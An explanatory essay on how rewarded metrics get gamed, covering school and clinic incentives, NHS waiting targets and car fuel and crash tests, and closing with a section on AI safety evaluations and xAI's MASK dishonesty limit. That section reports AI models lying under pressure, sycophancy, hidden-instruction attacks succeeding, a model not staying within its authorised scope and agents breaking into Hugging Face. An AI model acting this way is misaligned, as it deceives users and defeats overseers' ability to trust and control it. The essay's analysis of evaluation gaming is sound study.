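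Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied sixth graders after the same reform and fifth graders after a later one. They found no rise in maths or reading scores among the least academically advantaged pupils, and only mixed evidence of a rise among the most advantaged. They conclude that where a school system sets its standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different ability. They inferred this from the scores, which don't measure how teachers spent their time.

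A city's pass rate could rise even if its weakest pupils gained nothing, so a reform meant to help struggling pupils should be judged partly by its effect on them. These results don't mean that the weakest pupils learned less than before.

### Payments to clinics

Many health schemes have paid clinics for particular tests and treatments, as the British doctors' scheme did. *From Volume to Value* (Alrashed, Alobaidli and Alauddin, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials of financial incentives in primary care, eight in the United States, one in Switzerland and one in Nigeria. The payments improved what clinics did more reliably than they improved patients' health.

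One American trial, from 2003, paid clinics for their work on smoking. Staff became better at identifying smokers, but the payments had little effect on whether patients quit. In another trial, on preventing diabetes, incentives increased attendance at the programme but not overall weight loss. In both cases, the step that was easy to count improved, but the result it was meant to produce hardly changed.

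Other trials had more favourable results. In a 2013 trial, payments for preventing heart disease improved both doctors' prescribing and patients' blood pressure control. High blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks, so controlling it is much closer to a health benefit than recording that someone smokes. In the Swiss trial, better diabetes care continued for a time after the payments stopped.

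The most direct evidence of neglect comes from a pilot trial of payments for preventive screening, published in 2020. Patients got more of the rewarded checks, but staff spent more effort on documentation and some aspects of the consultation got worse. The multitask model predicts this when staff have to fit an extra task into an appointment of fixed length. A single pilot can't show how common the problem is.

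In the Nigerian trial, clinics provided more preventive care for mothers and children when their funding depended on results than under routine funding. If such payments come on top of a clinic's usual budget, either the extra money or the conditions attached to it could explain the improvement. To separate these effects, a trial needs a third group of clinics that receive the same amount with no conditions.

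The review is a limited guide. Alrashed and colleagues judged every trial to have at least some risk of bias, and rated the certainty of the evidence from very low to moderate. They also couldn't obtain 28 of the 68 database reports they wanted to read in full. Some of their ten trials didn't reward clinicians, including one that paid patients to attend a first appointment.

### England threatens, Wales does not

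By 2003, recorded waits were much shorter in English hospitals than elsewhere in the UK. The comparison is unusually informative because all four governments had broadly similar goals and increased health spending substantially from 2000. But only England published star ratings and sacked managers for failure. According to LSE, managers in Wales thought that failure would bring extra money. Gwyn Bevan, a professor at LSE, helped to develop the ratings and later studied them. By 2002, hospital waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales.

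Scotland's later improvement strengthens the case that the threats mattered. Scotland started with weaker sanctions, then held its hospitals more strictly to their targets, and its performance came to match England's. Some other feature of England might explain why waits fell there first, but it would less naturally explain Scotland's improvement. LSE's account describes the impact of its own professor's research, so it isn't a neutral source on how much the policy achieved.

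A similar difference appeared in schools. After Wales stopped publishing league tables of school results, a team in Bristol compared exam performance at age 16 in Wales and England and concluded that the change had lowered Welsh grades.

All these comparisons use only the rewarded metrics. They are good evidence that threats and publicity improve reported results, and some evidence that they improve actual performance. They can't show whether English hospitals neglected unrewarded care more than Welsh hospitals did.

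Bevan concludes from his research that targets with sanctions can work if they measure an important part of performance accurately and staff can't easily manipulate them. If a target is only a proxy, gaming may defeat its purpose. LSE gives the example of policing, where pressure to meet targets can make performance worse.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. LSE lists ambulance response times among the measures that are difficult to manipulate, but some English ambulance services seem to have manipulated them.

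### The four-hour target in emergency departments

English emergency departments had one of the strictest targets. From 2004, they had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the share to 95 per cent. According to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the target was a key part of hospitals' overall rating, hospitals faced a financial penalty for missing it, and managers could lose their jobs.

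Some hospitals gamed this target, for example by keeping patients outside in ambulances. The target could also distort medical decisions without anyone falsifying records. Suppose a patient has been in the department for three hours and fifty minutes, and the doctor needs another half an hour to decide whether they can safely go home. Admitting the patient to a ward ends the measured wait, but the bed costs money and the patient may not need it.

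In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) set out to measure how all this affected patients. They used "bunching", a method based on the crowding of results at a cut-off. It works in three steps.

1. Count how many patients leave the department at each length of stay. With a target, unusually many leave just before four hours.
2. Use the stays well away from four hours to estimate what the pattern would have been without the target.
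3. Treat the difference between the two patterns as the target's effect.

The target shortened affected patients' visits by an estimated 21 minutes. Doctors also gave these patients more intensive treatment and admitted more of them. Deaths among them fell by 14 per cent.

In *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London summarises an earlier version of the study and gives a smaller figure. The share of affected patients who died within a year of their visit fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, a relative fall of about 3 per cent, so the 14 per cent presumably refers to a shorter period after the visit. IFS estimates that there were about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, which implies roughly five million affected patients.

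The extra treatment and admissions were reasonable value for money. Each additional year of healthy life cost between £20,000 and £30,000, in line with what the NHS usually accepts when deciding which treatments to fund.

Patients may have lived longer because they waited less or because hospitals admitted more of them. The difference matters because hospitals could have admitted more patients without a time limit. In a VoxEU article, Gruber and colleagues compare groups of patients. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and did not fall more in the groups whose admissions rose most. The researchers think this strongly suggests that shorter waits were responsible, though they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove cause and effect.

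The evidence of gaming and the fall in deaths are compatible. Staff can falsify a recorded time, but not a patient's survival a year later. If some of the recorded times were false, the real saving was probably less than 21 minutes, but false times alone would not explain why fewer patients died.

A more serious doubt is that Gruber and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without the target, because every English emergency department had the same one. If that estimate is wrong, their figures for deaths may be wrong too. Their analysis also covers only the emergency patients whom the target affected. A full account would have to include patients waiting for planned operations, some of whom may have lost beds to extra emergency admissions.

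Western Australia introduced a four-hour rule in 2009, and a national target followed. Researchers led by the University of New South Wales tracked 16 hospitals before and after the change. Open Forum, an Australian policy website, reports that the targets reduced overcrowding, but that it remained unclear whether they reduced deaths within 30 days of a visit. This makes it less safe to assume that any four-hour limit will save lives, though it neither confirms nor contradicts the English result.

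### When does a reward harm other work?

The multitask model suggests four things to check: whether the tasks compete, how closely the metric follows the outcome, how large the reward is, and whether people have spare capacity. The table compares the best-documented cases on the points where they differ most. Its middle columns are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Case | Easy ways to raise the metric | Where the extra effort came from | Unrewarded outcomes |
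|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, prizes for schools | get enrolled pupils to sit the exam | sessions largely outside school hours | no clear change |
| India, pay for score gains | hold exam preparation sessions | unclear | improved |
| Chicago, probation and promotion | practise the skills in the Iowa test | partly from other subjects, probably | rose, but more slowly |
| England, four-hour target | treat sooner, or admit | more treatment and more beds | fewer deaths among affected patients |

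The Kenyan prizes did so little harm because preparation sessions didn't usually compete with ordinary lessons for time. Teachers usually held them in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. A Chicago teacher who wanted more maths during the school day had to take the time from something else, as did American clinics that tried to fit more screening into a consultation.

Whether a scheme does any good seems to depend on how closely its metric follows the outcome. Their past correlation matters less than whether the easiest way to raise the metric also helps people. Getting a Kenyan pupil to sit an exam raises the school's score at once but teaches the pupil almost nothing. Treating emergency patients sooner is harder, but if Gruber and colleagues are right, it saves some patients' lives.

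The size of the reward does not explain well why some schemes had better results than others. Kenyan teachers competing for a blanket or a suit produced narrow gains, while fewer patients died in English departments whose managers feared for their jobs. In the model, a larger bonus strengthens the scheme's effect on unrewarded work, whether good or bad. One American trial in the review by Alrashed and colleagues varied the size of the bonus, and larger payments improved the quality measures. To test the model, a trial would also have to measure unrewarded work.

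Spare capacity can protect unrewarded work, but it won't necessarily improve it. Kenyan teachers were absent a fifth of the time, so they could have done more of everything by coming to school more often. They didn't, because there was an easier way to win the prizes. English hospitals' spare capacity came from NHS funding, which was growing substantially every year when the government introduced its waiting targets, so they could meet at least part of the new demand with new money. If a budget stops growing while the target remains, hospitals have to take the extra effort from other patients, and a scheme that was harmless can start to cause neglect even though its rules haven't changed.

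## What happens when a fixed safety test decides how a product is sold?

Carmakers have responded to fixed tests in two different ways. Under the old European fuel test, official figures improved much faster than fuel consumption on the road. Under American crash ratings, cars did become safer for the people the tests covered, but protection for others in the same car lagged behind.

### Graded rewards and pass marks

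A graded reward pays slightly more for a slightly better result. British doctors, for example, earned £93 for each extra percentage point. With a pass mark, the whole reward depends on reaching a single score, and this incentive produces threshold effects.

That incentive can be stronger for a manufacturer than for a hospital. A hospital far below its target can give up on it and keep treating patients, but a manufacturer can't sell a product that falls below a legal minimum, so almost any way of gaining the last few points is worth trying. A pass mark also limits the pressure, because engineers can work on something else once the product is comfortably above it. With a graded reward, they would still have a reason to keep raising the score.

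Few real tests have only a pass mark. European law sets a target for the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of a carmaker's new cars and penalises carmakers that exceed it, and some governments also tax cars by their official CO2 figure. American crash ratings have four grades, and a car doesn't need a good grade to go on sale. But in both cases carmakers know the test in advance and can gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result.

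### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

For years, official fuel consumption figures in Europe came from the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a set pattern of speeds. Identical conditions made the results comparable, but engineers also knew exactly what the car would have to do.

In 2009 the EU replaced voluntary commitments on CO2 with mandatory targets. The annual fall in official emissions then rose from about 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Carmakers met the 2015 target two years early.

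The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared these figures with drivers' fuel use. Nearly all the carbon in fuel turns into CO2, so fuel records are enough to estimate emissions. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, including fuel cards, company fleets, magazine tests and Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. For new cars, real emissions were about 8 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 39 per cent above it in 2017.

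Over the same years the official average fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30 per cent. With the gap added back, the average on the road fell from about 184 to 165 grams, or 10 per cent. So roughly two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

Part of the gap has innocent causes. Air conditioning, for example, uses fuel on the road that the old test didn't count, and a fixed extra amount becomes a larger percentage as cars become more efficient. But this explains very little of the growth, because the 2001 gap of about 14 grams between road and laboratory would have been only about 11 per cent of the 2017 figure.

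People who log their fuel may also drive differently from others. That would bias the size of the gap, but it would explain its growth only if these drivers had become steadily less typical, and the gap grew in every sample. Changes in driving habits are also an unlikely cause. The 2014 edition of the ICCT series found that the gap jumped when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that the cause lies in the cars and how they were prepared for the test.

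The targets don't explain all of it either, because the gap was already growing before 2009. It grew faster after 2007, when carmakers may have been preparing for mandatory targets.

### Legal tuning and illegal software

Suppose a manufacturer has to lower a car's official CO2 figure by 10 grams. Improving the engine costs €50 per gram and saves fuel both in the test and on the road. Tuning the car to the test costs €10 per gram but saves nothing on the road, and it can remove at most 6 grams. The cheapest plan is to get 6 grams from tuning and 4 from the engine. The official figure then falls by 10 grams and the road figure by only 4, even though the readings are accurate and the manufacturer has broken no rules.

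This is gaming even though it is legal. Real tuning can be less clear-cut than in the example. A system that switches the engine off at traffic lights saves some fuel for everyone, but it saves more in a test with long stops than on a motorway.

The real figures are fairly similar to those in the example. ICCT (2024) estimates that, between 2009 and 2022, official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 grams per kilometre, after converting the newer results to the old scale, while their emissions on the road fell by 10 grams, from 172 to 162. The targets may therefore have reduced road emissions, but by much less than official emissions fell.

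Using software to cheat a test is a different offence. The "dieselgate" scandal of 2015 revealed that some carmakers had done this in laboratory tests (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Volkswagen was the most notorious, and its case mainly concerned air pollutants from diesel engines, not fuel consumption. Such software makes a car run one way in the laboratory and another way on the road, so repeating the laboratory test gives the same clean result each time.

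The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption cannot be used to identify which carmakers cheated, because legally tuning cars for the test also widens it. The gap grew across the whole industry for more than a decade before the scandal, then stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers may have become more careful, or they may have run out of ways to tune cars for the test.

### A better test and another gap

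From September 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). ICCT expected it to cut the gap roughly in half, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). At first the gap shrank by more than that. On Spritmonitor.de, it fell from 37 per cent for cars built in 2017 and approved under the old test to 8 per cent for cars approved under the new one in 2018.

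Most of this came from better measurement rather than from improvements to the cars. ICCT's conversion factor implies that the new test gives a figure about 21 per cent higher for the same car. A car that had an official figure of 100 under the old test and emitted 137 on the road would have a figure of 121 under the new one, so the gap would shrink from 37 to 13 per cent without any change to the car.

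The gap then began to grow again, though it is hard to say how fast. A January 2024 ICCT press release, *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions*, put it at 14 per cent for 2022. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used data from the same website but put it at only 11 to 12 per cent for 2021–2023. The paper also used a better source, the on-board fuel meters that new cars in the EU have carried since 2021. Readings from about 8 million cars show a gap of 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. Both sources show the gap growing, but the meter readings rose by only one point in two years.

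The gap between official and real emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. Their official figure depends on an assumption about how much of the driving is electric. Díaz and colleagues found that real emissions were 265 per cent above the official figure for 2021 cars and 401 per cent above it for 2023 cars, about five times the official value. They mainly blame the assumption, which overstates electric driving. This starts as proxy error, since carmakers haven't rigged anything, but it rewards them for selling cars that look much cleaner than they are. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, and The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers want the correction cancelled.

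Across all new cars, official emissions fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and estimated road emissions fell by 15 per cent. Nearly all the estimated road reduction came from battery-electric cars. Without them, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and estimated road emissions by 1 per cent.

By 2017 the EU had an on-road limit for air pollutants, and ICCT called for a similar one for CO2. The EU instead asked the European Commission to work out how to use the fuel meters. If a carmaker's gap grew, the Commission could tighten that carmaker's target by a matching amount, which would remove the profit from new tuning. No such mechanism has taken effect yet, so nobody knows how carmakers would respond.

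### Crash ratings that buyers notice

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit. Its ratings have no legal force, but they influence carmakers through publicity, annual awards and sales.

There is some evidence that buyers respond to test results. In August 2012 the Volvo S60 did well in a new IIHS test. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, reports that S60 sales rose by 41 per cent from the week before the announcement to the week after. But the week before was a poor one, and the rise was only 16 per cent compared with the week before that. The S60's share of Volvo sales, a steadier measure, went from 30 and 33 per cent in the two earlier weeks to 39 per cent in the week after the announcement. This evidence covers one model over four weeks and comes from a survey by the organisation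 that ran the test.

The institute's oldest crash test dates from 1995. A car with a dummy in the driver's seat hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour, striking it with 40 per cent of the car's front, on the driver's side. Most cars did badly at first. By 2012 nearly all earned the top rating, "good", so buyers could no longer use the test to tell which car was safer.

People were still dying in frontal crashes in these cars. About a quarter of the crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats involved only a corner of the car, as when it clips a tree. IIHS therefore added a small-overlap test, in which 25 per cent of the car's front hits a rigid barrier, again on the driver's side. The impact largely misses the structures that carmakers had strengthened. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal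 and four poor (Insurance Journal, 2012).

By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those went on to earn a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The study covered all frontal crashes, because police records don't identify the small-overlap kind, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger. But cars with good ratings may also be better designed in other ways, and the study adjusted only for things like the car's weight and the driver's age. The top grade added little, since drivers of "acceptable" cars were already 11 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones.

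IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The estimate compares actual deaths with the number expected if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. Carmakers would surely have made some of those improvements anyway, for instance because of government rules, so the tests themselves probably saved fewer lives.

Even a much smaller number would be better than what Europe got from its old fuel test. It is harder to do well in a crash test without protecting anyone, because the car has to survive a real impact. IIHS also crashes most of the cars itself, while European carmakers determined their own CO2 figures. Either difference could explain why the crash results were more reliable.

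### The side without a test

Most of the new protection went to the driver. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the 2015 Toyota RAV4, which did worst, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened.

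Some differences between the driver's and passenger's sides had causes other than neglect. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side. In two of the cars, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. IIHS itself had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first, because every car on the road has a driver.

The best evidence that the test shaped the cars comes from the same RAV4. When engineers ran the older 40 per cent test on its passenger side, it did about as well as on the driver's side, although the passenger side was weaker in the small-overlap test. IIHS suggests that the RAV4 did well on both sides in the older test because countries that drive on the left run it on the right side of the car, so a model sold worldwide has to be strong on both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it tested only the left side.

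None of this shows that the passenger's side had become weaker, since nobody had run the same test on older versions of these cars.

### The back seat

In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver in its 1995 test. The first 15 small SUVs it tested this way all had good ratings in the original version. *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (IIHS, 2022) reports that with the new dummy, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor.

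The back seat used to be safer than the front in a frontal crash, but in cars from model year 2007 onwards, belted people in the back were 46 per cent more likely to die than those in the front. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023) attributes this to better belts and airbags in the front. The back seat was no more dangerous than before. Carmakers had the technology to make it safer, but for years they mostly did not use it there.

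### How quickly carmakers caught up

Results improved within a few years of each new rating.

| What the test covers | Rated since | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, 40% overlap | 1995 | most poor or marginal | virtually all good by 2012 |
| Driver, 25% overlap | 2012 | 2 of 11 luxury cars good | two-thirds of 2017 models good, nearly all by 2023 |
| Front passenger, 25% overlap | 2017 | 1 of 7 small SUVs good (2016 trial) | 5 of 7 small SUVs good in 2018, nearly all by 2023 |
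| Rear passenger, 40% overlap | 2022 | 2 of 15 small SUVs good | 63 models met 2026 award rules that require a good result |

Carmakers seem to have responded fastest to the passenger-side test. In October 2017, 16 months after the trial, IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) announced the first official results, and IIHS made a good or acceptable rating a condition of its top award for 2018. Because the trial had used small SUVs, the fairer comparison is with the April 2018 results, in which five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating (FenderBender, 2018). However, the two groups of SUVs may have contained different models, and carmakers could submit their own test data for cars they expected to do well, subject to occasional checks.

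IIHS has tightened the back-seat requirement for its awards. In 2025 an acceptable result was enough for the basic award, but in 2026 both awards require a good one. Hyundai's Palisade shows how an award can depend on this one grade. The model was rated poor in 2023, and a later version was rated acceptable. Hyundai changed the rear seat-belt buckles in November 2025, and IIHS gives its higher award only to Palisades built after that. We can't tell from the rating alone whether the new buckles protect people in many kinds of crash or mainly in the kind tested.

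## How closely do AI safety evaluations resemble a rewarded metric?

Safety evaluations at the leading AI companies sometimes affect a model's release, and the company that wants the release usually runs the tests. But companies mostly choose their own tests, change them between models and weigh a bad result against other evidence. The target is therefore less fixed than the single exam in Chicago, and outsiders have less to check. Elon Musk's company xAI published the clearest pass mark, but still released models that failed it.

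### How companies decide on a release

Many large AI developers have a frontier safety policy, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

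OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. The framework defines both levels in words, not as scores. An internal group reviews test results and other evidence, then advises the company's leaders, who decide.

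In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause if a model crossed a threshold that required safeguards the company didn't have. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans ("Frontier Safety Roadmaps") and written assessments of the dangers ("Risk Reports").

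Staff have a strong reason to game a safety test if one bad score stops work worth billions. That incentive is weaker when the score is only one input to a written judgement, but so is the protection the test provides, because staff can leave the score alone and argue about what it means. An auditor would also find a lenient judgement harder to detect than a gamed score, because it leaves no trace like the spike in the data from hospitals that aimed for 92 per cent.

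### Low scores and good scores

A low score on dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, supports releasing it. So does a good score on behaviour evaluations, which measure what it does, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* why a company needs to measure both what a model knows and how often it complies with dangerous requests. They tested four older models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Judged only by their knowledge scores, the two models would have looked equally risky. At the time, most companies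 published only one of the two kinds of result.

Companies can also game the two kinds of test in different ways. To get a good behaviour score, a company can train its model on requests like those in the test. To get a low capability score, it would have to make the model worse or test it half-heartedly, for instance by giving it too little time. Making the model worse is expensive, because customers pay for many of the skills that would help an attacker, such as programming. Half-hearted testing costs little, but outsiders can run their own tests after the release and may find that the reported score was too low, a check that the Soviet factory manager who held back output did not face.

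For a while companies had no need to hold anything back, because their models did badly anyway. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from about the start of 2025, describes the argument that a model unable to do dangerous things must be safe to release. Researchers quoted in it expected this argument to fail soon. Two months after the release of a test on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, an OpenAI model had already scored 75 per cent, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts.

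In biology, such tests now give this argument little support. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 79 per cent at correcting laboratory instructions, the same as the experts, and 54 per cent on a virology test where experts scored 22 per cent. xAI responded with filters that block questions on restricted biology and chemistry.

xAI used a different standard for hacking. Grok 4.20 solved 53 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk, because it did not exceed other companies' best models. By that standard, a company can release any model that does not exceed its competitors' best, however dangerous those become.

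### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) published its first risk framework on 20 August 2025. One condition for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of about 1,000 questions. MASK works in three steps.

1. Put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and record its answer.
2. Ask about the same fact separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes.
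3. Count a lie if the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts it.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong two weeks later, criticised the limit, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. But the limit is unusually useful for studying gaming, because xAI publishes its MASK results in model cards, the documents that describe each new model. Models that can answer either directly or after working through the problem ("reasoning") have a separate rate for each mode.

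| Model | Figure published | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | standard |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 72% | standard |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | standard |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | standard |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | modified |
| Grok 4.5 | by August 2026 | 0.67% | regraded |
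| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | regraded |

Four of the six rates from 2025 lie between 43 and 49 per cent, just below the limit, which resembles the crowding in the ambulance and hospital data. The other two are far above the limit, and xAI released those models anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit. It says the model's 72 per cent rate is not a serious concern because the model is meant for programming, but acknowledges that customers can also use it as a general-purpose chatbot. If a company can release models that fail its own test, it has little reason to work for a narrow pass.

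The rates near 50 per cent have more ordinary explanations. One company's models share much of their training, so their scores would probably be similar anyway. xAI also published the limit with Grok 4's model card, so it probably knew about the 43 per cent rate when it chose 50. In that case it chose a limit to suit the model rather than training the model to meet the limit.

Luck can also affect whether a model passes. Grok 4.1 with reasoning passed by about ten questions in 1,000. If all 1,000 questions count, a model with a true rate of 51 per cent would score below 50 per cent about a quarter of the time. A company that tested three such versions would get at least one pass more than half the time, if the results were independent. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but readers can't rule it out from a model card that reports only one result.

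The best evidence against gaming comes from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Adding a short instruction to be truthful to the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, cut the dishonesty rate on MASK from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 per cent without. xAI published the higher rates, explaining that the prompt it had deployed contained no such instruction. A company determined to look good on the test would have added the instruction and published the lower rates. However, elsewhere in the card xAI claims that it did put this measure in place.

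### Results without a limit

The multitask model predicts that results without a limit may suffer. xAI set no numerical limit on sycophancy, meaning that the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the sycophancy rate rose from 7 per cent for Grok 4 to 19 per cent for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23 per cent without. But dishonesty also rose slightly, so effort doesn't seem to have shifted from reducing sycophancy to reducing dishonesty.

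Grok 4.20 fits the prediction better. Its dishonesty rate was 27 per cent, well below Grok 4.1's. But on a test of harmful tasks that take several steps, its failure rate was 30 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent. The tests may not have used the same settings for both models.

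xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 lies less because it follows instructions better. It also reports that better instruction-following made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. If both claims are right, one change in training improved the result with a limit and worsened another result without one. Two safety goals can therefore compete even if nobody neglects either of them. This is still not evidence that xAI's staff moved their work towards MASK.

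A limit can also leave out the part of a danger that is hardest to prevent. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) kept the limit for MASK and required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions seeking restricted knowledge of biology or chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 tests a month earlier, the filter for such questions missed 3 per cent of those on biology, but 20 per cent when they came with text designed to get around it. The model itself might have refused some of the questions the filter missed, but a company can meet a limit based on plain questions without stopping disguised ones.

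### A changing test and a vanished limit

The later MASK results aren't comparable with the early ones. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a "modified version" of the test without explaining the change. The model card compares the new result of 27 per cent with 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI had published the same 43 per cent for the standard version, so the card may be comparing results from two different tests.

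On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limits, for MASK or anything else. xAI instead sorts dangers into risk tiers and decides by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July, the day Axios published *Scoop* (2026).

The dishonesty rates then fell to about 1 per cent, at least partly because the grading had changed. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, since playing a role isn't lying. By then xAI no longer had a limit to meet, although a low figure is still good publicity. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27 per cent came from the grading. xAI corrected the MASK results again five days after first publishing the card.

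The Grok results show that a published pass mark can mean little when the company that sets it also runs the test, decides what happens after a failure and can withdraw the mark. British doctors had none of these powers. They recorded their own results, but the government set the indicators and paid only for points they had earned.

### When test results held back a release

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence that a test result can hurt a company. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was good enough at hacking to count as Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the company's first model to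 reach that level.

Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. A high capability score therefore changed the terms of the release without preventing it. A company that expects this outcome has less reason to hide a dangerous ability than one that expects to be unable to release the product at all.

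In internal tests, the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within the scope that OpenAI had authorised. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

These decisions show that bad test results can restrain the release of a valuable product, but the tests may not have been the only reason. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI had recently seen what a model can do when it exceeds its authority. Outsiders also hear mostly about the results that companies act on. If another company got a similar result and released its model anyway, the public might never find out.

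### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet that duty. xAI's June 2026 framework follows the code's terms and lists possible evaluations, including question sets, benchmarks, attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. The company chooses which to use.

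California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The legal definition of such a risk, which xAI quotes, covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois is due to require audits from 2028.

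The AI rules in the EU, California and New York don't set specific tests or a pass mark, whereas Europe's old fuel test required every carmaker to run the same driving cycle. Without a shared test, AI developers have no single legal target to tune their models to, but regulators also can't compare the results to see which company did worst.

California's approach may even discourage numerical limits, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a promise to keep a rate below 50 per cent than a promise to make an overall judgement. xAI removed its limits within six months of the law taking effect, but it was also rewriting its framework to follow the EU code, so the timing doesn't show that the law was the reason.

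### Who keeps the tests up to date?

Most published safety benchmarks go unchanged because nobody maintains them. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five creators of such benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his, while the other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The participants knew the risks, and one raised Goodhart's law without being asked. The participant who did update his benchmark gave each set of questions an estimated expiry date, because he assumed that AI companies would collect any published question and train on it. The others did not update theirs because they had too little time or money, or no new data. One had planned to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether any developer was using it.

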